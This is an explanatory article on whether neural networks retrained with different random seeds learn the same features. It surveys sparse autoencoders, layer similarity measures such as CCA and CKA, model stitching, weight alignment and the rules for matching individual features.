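# Features shared by independently trained neural networks, and how to find them by intersection

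## What it means for a feature to recur across training runs

An artificial neural network is a program with many adjustable values, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps until the network does its task well. The computer generates the random weights from a single number, the seed, so changing only the seed produces a second network trained the same way. The two networks usually reach about the same score, but they may or may not use the same internal parts to do it.

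*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) tested whether the same features form in four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. The networks shared an architecture adapted from the convolutional network AlexNet and learned from the same ImageNet photographs. They reached similar accuracies, from 58.65 to 58.84 per cent, but their features only partly matched. Some features formed reliably in several of the networks, while others formed in only one.

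Networks with the same score can still give different answers. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, gave multiple-choice questions to language models (networks that learn to predict text) that differed only in seed. Accuracy at a given model size was nearly constant across seeds, with two exceptions. Yet agreement on individual answers settled at a Cohen's κ of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two networks can therefore reach the same accuracy partly by getting different questions right, which is some reason to doubt, even before examining them, that they are identical inside.

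### Neurons, directions and dictionaries

When a network processes an input, each neuron produces a number called its activation. The activations of all *n* neurons in a layer form a list of *n* numbers, which can be treated as a point or vector in *n*-dimensional space. In the simplest case, a single neuron has a meaning that people can understand. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in the vision network InceptionV1 that fire for curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most strongly to a different orientation, and together they cover all orientations.

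Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call them polysemantic. One InceptionV1 neuron fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have no visible property in common. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a language model neuron that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons are the main reason for studying directions as well as neurons. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, and it can have one clear meaning even when no single neuron does.

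The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours represented as arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Projecting the layer's activation onto the red arrow tests for red. The result is 1 if only red is present and −½ if only green or only blue is present, and a unit that sets negative values to zero removes this error. The method fails when red and green occur together, because the result for each is ½ instead of 1. Superposition therefore works well only when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active on any one input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks, but cautioned that it is "very unclear what to generalize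 to real networks".

If a layer does store its features this way, a researcher has to recover a long list of directions from a shorter list of neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) treats this as an instance of an older problem, sparse dictionary learning. The tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites each activation vector **x** as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

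$$\mathbf{x} \;\approx\; \hat{\mathbf{x}} \;=\; \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **d**₁ to **d**_M are the dictionary's directions, with *M* usually much larger than the number of neurons; *f*ᵢ(**x**) is the strength of direction *i*, which is zero for most *i* on any given input; and **b** is a constant offset. The SAE's encoder computes the strengths, and its decoder holds the directions. Training adjusts both to reduce the reconstruction error ‖**x** − **x̂**‖². To limit the number of nonzero terms in the sum, some designs penalize the total of the strengths, and others keep only the *k* largest strengths and set the rest to zero. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a one-layer language model and, according to Anthropic's summary of the paper, extracted more than 4,000 features from 512 neurons.

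A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, but in practice researchers always identify it with something measurable, whether a neuron, a direction or a dictionary element. A claim that features recur across training runs can be true for one of these and false for another.

Attention heads and circuits, which are larger parts of a network, also matter. Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, contain attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. For each word or word fragment (token), a head computes a row of scores that determine how much it draws from each available position. An induction head, for example, draws on whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, which lets the model continue a repeated phrase. A circuit is a subgraph of components and connections that accounts for some behaviour. In InceptionV1,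 Olah and colleagues trace a car detector that combines window features at the top of its receptive field with wheel features at the bottom. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, rather than keeping a pure car neuron, so this circuit is also an example of superposition.

### The universality hypothesis and the case for intersection

Olah and colleagues made three deliberately speculative claims about neural networks. The third, the universality hypothesis, is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They had observed curve detectors, and detectors for boundaries between coarse and fine texture, in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, four vision networks of different design. They had also observed a couple of such low-level features in networks trained on pictures of places instead of ImageNet's objects. They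 called this evidence anecdotal. They also noted that two neurons can be highly correlated and still detect different things, as detectors for fur texture and dog bodies would. Later work has had to deal with the same difficulty.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" suggests that if the universality hypothesis holds in its strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and look for those features in each new model. If the hypothesis is mostly false, they would have to study a few important models one at a time and start again whenever those models change. Intermediate cases are possible, and later authors distinguish strong from weak universality.

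Retraining with a new seed is the mildest test of universality, because the architecture, data and task all stay the same. A feature that doesn't recur even then is a poor candidate for universality, but recurrence doesn't show that the feature would also appear with a different architecture, dataset or task.

Comparing features across runs also has a more practical use as a filter. A researcher trains an ensemble, which is a set of networks made with the same recipe but different seeds, then lists the features of one network and looks for a match to each in every other run. A match is a feature that meets a chosen similarity threshold under a stated similarity measure and pairing rule. A feature's reappearance rate is the share of the other runs that contain a match, and the strict intersection is the set of features with a match in every other run. This filter should remove features that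 arose by chance in one run and keep those that any network would learn from the task and data.

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes an artifact, which is one particular trained model, from the procedure that made it, which includes the architecture, the training data, the way of drawing starting weights and the quantity that training minimises. An experiment on one model supports conclusions about the artifact, but most readers want conclusions about the procedure or about the world that the data describe. The filter is meant to support these broader conclusions. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A circuit found in a model trained on data about a disease is not a definitive account of the disease until researchers have found it consistently in retrained copies. Without that check, a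 feature that seems to explain a diagnosis may be spurious.

Intersecting runs that differ only in their seed cannot separate features the task requires from features forced by other parts of the training procedure. Every run in the ensemble shares the same architecture, optimiser and data, so the intersection also keeps features that come from biases of the architecture or optimiser, or from errors in the data. A feature missing from the intersection may still matter, since a task may have several good solutions and a network may make real use of a feature that belongs to only one of them.

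### Three kinds of repetition

Researchers describe quite different experiments as running something again "with another seed", and the results bear on different questions.

Retraining a model with a new model seed produces a different network, because the seed sets the starting weights and often the order of the training data. Universality concerns whether features recur across such networks. If a feature disappears under a new model seed, and the method of finding it is reliable, then the feature was specific to the original network.

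Retraining the dictionary does not change the model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the activations of one fixed language model, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the random starting weights of the SAE. The number that sets those weights is called the dictionary seed. Because the model is the same in both cases, any difference between the features the two SAEs learn comes from the SAEs. They found many such differences, and concluded that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activation space, not a complete list of the features that the model "truly" uses. Agreement across dictionary seeds is not evidence of what a retrained model would contain.

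The third kind is to rerun an analysis on the same model, for example by searching for the same circuit with a new sample of prompts. The model and any dictionary stay fixed, so any change in the result comes from the sample or from randomness in the method. A researcher who has not measured this variation can easily mistake it for a difference between models.

These sources of variation add up. Suppose someone trains one SAE on each of two language models and finds matches for a third of the features. The other two thirds may be unmatched because the models differ, or because two SAEs would disagree that much even on a single model. A claim about model seeds therefore needs a baseline that measures how much SAEs disagree when only the dictionary seed changes.

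Sellam and colleagues built a statistical procedure for a closely related problem, the measurement of performance. They separate the seed of the original training, the seed of fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) and the choice of test examples. Let *L̂*(*S*ⱼ) be the measured performance of the run with seed *S*ⱼ. The quantity of interest is the expected performance over all seeds, which they estimate from *n* runs by

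$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\hat{L}(S_j)$$

The Multi-Bootstrap resamples the training runs and the test examples separately, both with replacement, then recomputes the average. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the averages measures the combined uncertainty from the choice of seeds and test examples. The uncertainty from seeds cannot be estimated with only one trained model.

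### What a model seed changes

"Only the seed differs" can mean more than one thing. The four networks of Li and colleagues differed in their starting weights. In MultiBERTs and PolyPythias, the seed controls both the starting weights and the shuffling of the training data. In PolyPythias, it also changes the training sequences themselves, because the code shuffles whole documents before packing them into sequences of 2,049 tokens. Each seed therefore produces sequences that no other run contains, although the underlying text is the same.

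When a feature fails to recur between two such runs, the cause could be the difference in data or in starting weights. van der Wal and colleagues released extra models at one size, 160 million parameters (weights), that help separate these causes. Three runs vary only the data, and three vary only the starting weights. Three runs of each kind are enough to notice a large effect but probably too few to measure a small one.

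With a new seed, the numbering of neurons also loses its meaning. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes, so neuron 12 in one run has no particular relation to neuron 12 in the next. Every comparison therefore has to first work out which neurons correspond.

### Public sets of repeated runs

Training a network many times takes a lot of compute. Each of the 25 MultiBERTs runs took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU v2 chips, or about 1,728 chip-hours. Much research on recurrence therefore depends on sets of networks that others have trained and released.

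| Set | Models | Intermediate checkpoints | What differs between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs (2021) | 25 of BERT-Base (12 layers) | 28 each for 5 of the runs | Starting weights and data order |
| Stanford Mistral (2021) | 5 of GPT-2 Small (124M parameters), 5 of GPT-2 Medium (355M) | 610 per run | Random seed |
| PolyPythias (2025) | 10 at each of 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M parameters | 154 per run | Starting weights and data order; six extra 160M runs vary one alone |

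BERT is an encoder, a model that learns to fill in masked words using the text on both sides. Sellam and colleagues followed the original recipe closely but not exactly, and compared their 25 models with the BERT that Google had released. On most tasks the original scored within their range, but it beat all 25 on a test of whether two questions mean the same thing and scored below them on a reading-comprehension test. Differences in the training set-up may explain part of this. Still, thousands of papers had reported on BERT, often based on a single checkpoint, and the comparison shows how much one checkpoint can differ from others trained in nearly the same way.

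The Mistral models are decoders, which predict the next token from the preceding text. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2021) trained them on OpenWebText for 400,000 steps each and released them partly to encourage research on interpretability and randomness. Papers that use them sometimes refer to the individual runs by name; Stanford CRFM's *Download Models* lists Alias, Battlestar, Caprica, Darkmatter and Expanse for the small size and five names from Tolkien for the medium. During training, attention values overflowed the 16-bit number format and crashed runs until the team changed how the model computed them. The team warned that many of the runs that finished might still have "structural flaws", because a diagnostic of numerical stability was noticeably lower for some than for others.

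PolyPythias extends Pythia, a family of decoders that the research group EleutherAI trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text. It adds nine runs to the existing one at each of five sizes. PolyPythias also trains simple classifiers on the models' activations to predict parts of speech, named entities and five other kinds of linguistic information, and finds that this information emerged along similar paths across seeds. This is evidence that the runs encode the same information, but not that they share features, since two networks can encode parts of speech equally well in quite different directions.

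Two of the fifty runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters, had sudden spikes in training loss and finished with accuracy more than two standard deviations from the mean for that size. Failed runs like these matter more for intersection than for averages, because a strict intersection requires a match in every run. One failed run can therefore remove features that all the others share. Anyone who uses the 410M set has to decide whether to include those two seeds before counting shared features.

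All these models are small. Van der Wal and colleagues say computing costs limited them to 410 million parameters. They mention an ensemble of ten Llama-2 models with 7 billion parameters each, but its intermediate checkpoints remain unreleased. Other groups train their own, even smaller models. Bali and colleagues trained 50 copies of each of their two-, four- and eight-layer designs, but only five of each design at the scale of GPT-2 Small.

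## Comparing whole layers of two networks

Two trained networks can compute exactly the same function with different weights, so subtracting one list of weights from the other is not a reliable way to compare them.

### Changes that leave the function alone

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\,x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,x_2), \qquad y = 2h_1 + 5h_2$$

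For the input (4, 1), the hidden activations are (3, 1) and the output is 11. Suppose a second network has the same two neurons in the opposite order, with their outgoing weights swapped to match. Its activations for this input are (1, 3), but its output is still 11, and the two networks' outputs match on every other input too. All six weights nevertheless differ from the first network's weights in the same positions. Averaging the two sets of weights position by position gives two identical neurons, each computing max(0, *x*₁/2). For the same input, the averaged network outputs 14 instead of 11, and its output no longer depends on *x*₂.

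Let *P* be a permutation matrix that reorders the neurons in a layer. The network's output stays the same if we replace the layer's weights *W*ₗ with *PW*ₗ, its offsets *b*ₗ with *Pb*ₗ, and the next layer's weights *W*ₗ₊₁ with *W*ₗ₊₁*P*ᵀ. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives the number of such reorderings as about 10³⁴⁹⁸ for a plain network with three layers of 512 neurons, and about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for the image classifier ResNet50.

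Reordering neurons is harmless because max(0, ·) acts on each one separately. A rotation mixes neurons, so it generally changes the result of such a step. But when one linear map feeds directly into another, applying the inverse rotation to the second map's input undoes a rotation *R* of the first map's output. The residual stream of a transformer, the running vector to which every layer adds its output, is close to this case, although normalisation steps complicate it. So there is little reason to expect coordinate 12 of the stream to mean the same thing in two training runs.

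A similarity measure therefore has to ignore some differences between layers, and its result depends largely on which ones. It can ignore only reorderings of the neurons, all rotations, or all invertible linear maps, which can also stretch some directions and shrink others.

### Canonical correlation

The measures below compare two tables of activations, *X* and *Y*. A researcher runs both networks on the same *n* inputs and records one layer of the first network in *X* and one layer of the second in *Y*. Each row is an input and each column is a neuron, with the column's mean subtracted. *X* has *p*₁ columns and *Y* has *p*₂, where *p*₁ ≤ *p*₂. A given row represents the same input in both tables, but neurons in the same column position need not match.

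Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted combination of the neurons in *X* and another of the neurons in *Y* that correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until it has *p*₁ pairs. If **a**ᵢ and **b**ᵢ hold the weights of pair *i*, the correlation of that pair and the mean over all pairs are

$$\rho_i = \operatorname{corr}(X\mathbf{a}_i,\; Y\mathbf{b}_i), \qquad \bar{\rho} = \frac{\rho_1 + \rho_2 + \dots + \rho_{p_1}}{p_1}$$

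The mean correlation ρ̄ is unaffected by any invertible linear map of either layer. One argument for this invariance is that the next layer can undo such a map by adjusting its weights. But CCA therefore gives a direction that carries most of a layer's activity the same influence as one that barely varies. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, also proved that no measure with this invariance can distinguish layers that have at least as many independent directions as there are inputs. With that many directions, some combination of neurons can reproduce any list of *n* values, so CCA can always find a perfect correlation.

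Two variants reduce the influence of minor directions. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first reduces each layer to its largest principal components, the directions of greatest variance, keeping enough to explain a fixed share such as 99 per cent. It discards the rest and gives equal weight to what remains. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) replaces the plain mean by a weighted one:

$$\rho_{\text{PW}} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\,\rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j \left|\langle X\mathbf{a}_i,\; \mathbf{x}_j\rangle\right|$$

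Here **x**ⱼ is the column of activations of neuron *j*, so a correlation gets more weight when its direction accounts for more of the activity in *X*. The weights come from *X* alone, so exchanging the two networks can change the score.

### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith and colleagues proposed comparing relations between inputs instead of combinations of neurons. For each network, the table *XX*ᵀ contains the inner product of the activation vectors for every pair of inputs, which measures how alike the network makes them. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, each treated as one long list of numbers:

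$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\mathsf T}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\mathsf T}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\mathsf T}Y\|_F} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_j)^2}{\sqrt{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i^2\big)\big(\sum_j\mu_j^2\big)}}$$

The norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries. In the second form, **u**ᵢ is the pattern of *X*'s *i*-th principal component across the inputs, and λᵢ is proportional to that component's variance; **v**ⱼ and μⱼ are the corresponding quantities for *Y*. The λ and μ terms make the large components dominate; without these terms, the expression would be a form of CCA.

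CKA ignores rotations, including reorderings of neurons, and uniform changes of scale, but nothing else. For example, if a neuron applies max(0, ·), multiplying its incoming weights and offset by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change what the network computes. Yet doing this to one neuron in a layer of two uncorrelated neurons with equal variance gives a CKA of only 0.71 between the old and new versions, while every canonical correlation is 1. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that linear CKA can even tend to zero between networks that compute the same function. Duplicating neurons is enough to cause this. If copies of a neuron split its outgoing weight between them, the output doesn't change, but with many copies that neuron dominates the score.

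### Stitching

Instead of comparing activations, a researcher can test whether one network's later layers can use them. Stitching joins the early layers of network A to the late layers of network B through a small trainable map *s*:

$$\text{stitched}(x) = B_{>\ell}\big(s(A_{\le \ell}(x))\big)$$

The researcher freezes A and B, trains only *s*, and compares the stitched network's accuracy with B's. *s* is usually linear, because a more powerful map could learn the task itself. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) traces the idea to Lenc and Vedaldi, who in 2015 proposed judging two representations by how well one can replace the other. Stitching has an advantage over CKA because a loss of accuracy is easy to interpret. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) points out that CKA's values have no intuitive meaning.

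But two networks can be stitched successfully without sharing the same features. If A recognised bananas by their colour and B by their shape, a linear map could send A's colour direction to B's shape direction, and the combined network would still answer "banana". *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) contrasts two ways of fitting *s*, by the final task loss or by matching the representations directly. The map in the banana example could do well on the task loss. Direct matching is stricter, because *s* has to reproduce B's activations and not just its answers.

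### Aligning the weights themselves

If reordering were the only difference between two runs, it would be possible to undo it and compare the weights after all. Ainsworth and colleagues tried this and tested the result by averaging. Let Θ_A and Θ_B be the full sets of weights and 𝓛 the loss, the error that training minimises. The loss barrier is the highest loss on the straight line between the two networks, less the mean of their own losses:

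$$\max_{\lambda\in[0,1]} \mathcal{L}\big((1-\lambda)\Theta_A + \lambda\Theta_B\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta_A)+\mathcal{L}(\Theta_B)\big)$$

In the two-neuron example, putting the second network's neurons back in order removes the barrier. For real networks, there may or may not be a reordering that removes it.

They search for such a permutation in three ways. Activation matching pairs neurons that respond alike to the training data. This is a standard assignment problem, which fast algorithms solve exactly, one layer at a time. Weight matching uses no data and looks for the reordering that brings B's weights closest to A's. Reordering one layer changes the best order for its neighbours, and the exact problem is intractable for deep networks, so their algorithm improves one layer at a time until nothing changes, usually within seconds or minutes. The last method trains the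 permutation directly to lower the loss of the averaged network. It gives the best results but takes much more computation.

All three methods remove the barrier on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, weight matching removes it between two ResNets, but only when the networks are several times wider than standard. On ImageNet the barrier falls by 67 per cent. Early in training, the method finds no barrier-free line. Ainsworth and colleagues also construct artificial solutions that no reordering can connect. When the method fails, the reason is unclear. The search covers only a tiny part of the possible reorderings, so it may have missed a good one, or narrow networks may differ by more than a reordering.

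A low barrier is evidence that the neurons of two networks match well enough for the averaged network to work. It is weaker evidence that each pair of neurons detects the same thing, because a wide layer may tolerate many poor matches. The published extension to many models aligns each model to the average of the others, but *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) argues that the average of unaligned networks is generally a bad network and so a poor target. The paper proposes merging models in pairs, then merging the results in pairs.

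### Two seed experiments with opposite conclusions

Kornblith and colleagues devised a simple test for any similarity measure. They trained ten convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with the same ten-layer design but different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they used the measure to find the most similar layer of another. If the measure is good, that layer should be at the same depth.

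| Measure | Correct layer found (%) |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 |

Guessing would be right about one time in ten, so most of the CCA family did little better than chance, and the plain mean did much worse. The gap depends on the architecture. In transformers, where the compared layers all have the same width, every measure found corresponding layers at a non-trivial rate, and one form of CCA was among the best. CKA between retrained convolutional networks rose towards 1 as layers became wider, and levelled off at smaller widths in early layers than in late ones.

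A year earlier, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) had reached a much less encouraging conclusion in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*. They asked which sets of neurons in two networks span the same space of responses, using VGG and ResNet networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with five seeds per experiment. A set *X*′ from one network and a set *Y*′ from the other match if linear combinations of the neurons in *Y*′ reproduce every neuron in *X*′ to within a relative error ε, and vice versa. Their algorithm starts with all the neurons in both layers and deletes any that the other layer's remaining neurons can't reproduce. Each deletion leaves fewer neurons to build from, so the algorithm repeats this check until no more can be deleted. The score is the share of neurons left.

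The score was very low for most convolutional layers, and almost zero for those in deep networks. It was higher near the input and sometimes near the output, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the networks sharing the same images and correct answers. Even there, the matches rarely divided into small groups. In one layer near the output, the smallest indivisible matches they plotted involved roughly 85 to 110 neurons. They concluded that almost no single neuron or small set of neurons learned the same representation in both networks, but left open whether the networks really differed that much or subspace matching was a poor measure.

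Both results can be true of the same pair of networks. Kornblith and colleagues found that their networks agreed mainly along the few directions of highest variance. In the last layer before the output, which had 64 neurons, the shared subspace had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes.

An invented example with the same dimensions shows how much the scores can differ. Suppose 80 per cent of each neuron's variance lies in ten directions that both networks share, spread evenly among them, and the other 20 per cent lies in 54 directions unique to each network. Linear CKA is then 0.99, because it weights directions by their variance and each private direction has very little. Mean CCA is only 10/64, or 0.16, because it counts all 64 directions equally. The subspace match at ε = 0.3 is zero. The best reconstruction of any neuron misses the private 20 per cent of its variance,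 which gives a relative error of √0.2 ≈ 0.45. This exceeds ε, so the algorithm deletes every neuron.

The layer-finding test is also comparative. A score of 99.3 per cent means that the layer at the same depth was nearly always more similar than the alternatives, but the two layers could still differ greatly.

### How CKA fails

CKA's dependence on high-variance directions also makes it easy to mislead. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, took two identical copies of a layer's activations and moved some of the points in one copy by a distance *c* in a fixed direction. Let *S* be the points left in place and ρ their share of the total, at most one half. As *c* grows, linear CKA between the copies tends to

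$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\mathbb{E}_{x\in S}[x]\|^2}{\mathbb{E}_{x\in X}\big[\|x\|^2\big]}\cdot\sqrt{\dim_{\text{PR}}(X)}$$

where dim_PR is an estimate of the number of dimensions that the activations effectively occupy. Because the activations are centred, moving one point is equivalent to moving all the others the opposite way, so the formula also covers a single outlier. With 10,000 inputs the first factor is then about 0.0001. For a point of typical length and an effective dimension of 100, CKA falls to about 0.001 although 9,999 of the 10,000 points are the same.

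The shift need not affect what the network does. If the next layer's weights are orthogonal to the direction of movement, that layer's output stays the same. Davari and colleagues also show that moving one class of points away from another can lower CKA even when the same flat boundary still separates them by the same margin. They then adjust networks to raise or lower CKA as they choose, with little change in behaviour.

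CKA can also be too high. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that the standard estimate approaches 1 even for unrelated random data as the number of neurons grows relative to the number of inputs, and describes a debiased version that corrects this. Separately, Davari and colleagues, citing earlier work by Ding and colleagues, report that deleting low-variance components can damage the information in a layer while barely changing CKA.

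CKA also does little to predict how networks trained with different seeds differ in behaviour. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) compared such networks on CIFAR-10C, a set of corrupted images. The rank correlation between CKA and differences in behaviour ranged from −0.15 to 0.16 across the types of corruption. A measure based on the best rotation between two layers did no better.

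### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed a much broader claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even across architectures and between images and text. Their main evidence was that similarity scores between vision and language models rose with capability.

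Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons those scores can rise without any convergence. Wider layers raise the CKA expected by chance, and deeper models have more pairs of layers from which to pick the highest score. They corrected for both by shuffling which image goes with which text and measuring similarity relative to the shuffled scores. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between linear CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. Agreement about each input's ten nearest neighbours still had a correlation near 0.85 with language ability, so they proposed that models converge only on local neighbourhoods.

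*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied that this comparison combines two others, one between local and global structure and one between the identity of related inputs and the distances between them. The paper also measured agreement on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and found the same rising trend as for neighbours. Scores fell at both scales when distances also had to agree. Under a setting that cuts a link's weight by more than half for a 10 per cent difference in distance, 39 per cent of the neighbour score and 35 per cent of the tree score remained. Models may therefore agree on which inputs belong together without agreeing on how far apart they are. The models in these studies differ in data, design and modality, so the results do not measure the effect of the random seed.

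### From layers to features

Even a perfect layer score doesn't show which features two networks share. In the two-neuron example, rotating the activations by 45 degrees gives two new neurons, proportional to *h*₁ + *h*₂ and *h*₁ − *h*₂. The CKA between the original and rotated layers is exactly 1, although neither new neuron responds like either of the old ones. The two layers share a space, but whether they share features depends on whether a feature is defined as a neuron or as a direction in that space.

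A high but imperfect score can also hide missing features, especially rare ones. A feature that is 1 on one input in a thousand and 0 on the rest has a variance of about 0.001, compared with 0.25 for one that is 1 half the time. CKA weights components by products of variances, so when both networks share the rare feature, it contributes about 60,000 times less to the numerator than a shared common one. One network could lack hundreds of such rare features with hardly any effect on the score, even though sparse autoencoders are designed to find features of this kind. The same caution applies to reports that the residual stream is stable across retrained language models. Finding which features recur requires matching them individually, as Li and colleagues did with neurons in vision networks.

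## Matching single features and testing whether a match is the same feature

To match features one at a time, a researcher first scores how similar each feature of run A is to each feature of run B. The researcher then uses a rule to pair features based on these scores, sets a threshold for which pairs count as matches, and estimates how many matches unrelated features would produce by chance. A different choice at any of these steps can change the result. Paulo and Belrose report that SAEs with 131,000 dictionary elements shared only 30 per cent of their features across seeds, but this figure depends on how they defined a match as well as on what the SAEs learned.

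### Similarity between two features

If two SAEs read the same layer of the same model, their directions lie in the same space, and a researcher can compare them directly. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between a decoder direction **d**ᵢ from one SAE and a decoder direction **e**ⱼ from the other:

$$\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{e}_j)=\frac{\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{e}_j}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{e}_j\|}$$

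The cosine similarity of two feature directions is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Computing it requires the two trained SAEs but no data.

Papers differ in whether they keep the sign of the cosine. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps it, so opposite directions never match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) takes the absolute value, which counts opposite directions as a match. The signed version seems better suited to SAEs whose strengths are never negative, because two opposite directions then always push the activations in opposite ways.

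Comparing decoder directions covers only half of a dictionary element, because a separate encoder direction largely determines which inputs activate it. Jedryszek and Crook trained SAEs directly on the pixels of MNIST digits with three dictionary seeds. In one set-up, 48.28 per cent of elements had a decoder cosine above 0.7 with some element of the other SAE. Only 1.74 per cent met a stricter rule, which required the encoders and the decoders to give the same one-to-one partner, with both cosines above 0.7. The same SAEs can therefore appear to share about half of their features or almost none, depending on the rule. The drop isn't due to the encoders alone, because the stricter rule also added the one-to-one requirement.

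When the models themselves differ, their coordinates have no common meaning and the cosine between directions is useless. Researchers instead run both models on the same inputs and correlate the activations. If *f*ᵢ(*x*) and *g*ⱼ(*x*) are the activations of two features on input *x*, and bars denote means over all the inputs, the correlation is

$$r_{ij}=\frac{\sum_x (f_i(x)-\bar f_i)(g_j(x)-\bar g_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_x (f_i(x)-\bar f_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_x (g_j(x)-\bar g_j)^2}}$$

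If two rare features are each either on or off, their correlation is about *m*/√(*n*₁*n*₂), where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of inputs each feature is on for, and *m* is the number of inputs both are on for. For example, if one feature is on for 100 inputs and the other is on for those 100 and another 100, their correlation is about 0.71. They would pass a threshold of 0.7 even though the second feature is on for twice as many inputs.

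Correlation can also produce false matches when there are too few inputs. If a feature is on for only one input in a sample of 1,000, it correlates perfectly with any other feature that is on for that input alone. Among 5,000 unrelated features that are each on for one random input, at least one will almost certainly match it by chance. Using a larger sample helps, as does excluding features that are on for only a few inputs.

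### Pairing rules

Suppose each run has three features, with these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.65 |

Best match pairs each A feature with the highest-scoring B feature in its row, even if another A feature has the same partner. Mutual best match keeps a pair only if each feature is the other's best match. One-to-one assignment allows each feature only one partner and chooses the pairs with the highest total score. Researchers often call it Hungarian matching, after the algorithm that finds these pairs.

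| Rule | Partner of A1 | Partner of A2 | Partner of A3 | Matches at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best match | B1 (0.90) | B1 (0.88) | B3 (0.65) | 2 |
| Mutual best match | B1 (0.90) | none | B3 (0.65) | 1 |
| One-to-one assignment | B2 (0.85) | B1 (0.88) | B3 (0.65) | 2 |

A2 has no mutual best match because its best match, B1, is more similar to A1. The one-to-one assignment pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.73. It leaves out the highest score in the table, 0.90, because the pairing that includes that score totals only 1.30.

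The right rule depends on why B1 resembles both A1 and A2. If run B has merged two features that run A keeps apart, B1 is the counterpart of both, and only best match records this. If both runs contain the same features with some noise, a one-to-one assignment makes more sense. It can still lose good pairs, because it maximises the total score rather than the number of pairs above the threshold. For example, if A1 scores 0.72 with B1 and 0.95 with B2, and A2 scores 0.55 with B1 and 0.72 with B2, it pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because their total is 1.50 rather than 1.44. Only one of these pairs reaches a threshold of 0.7, although both would under the opposite pairing.

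The best matches also depend on which run the search starts from. In the worked table, a search from run B gives A1 as the best match for both B1 and B2. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* averages over all six ordered pairs of its three seeds to account for this.

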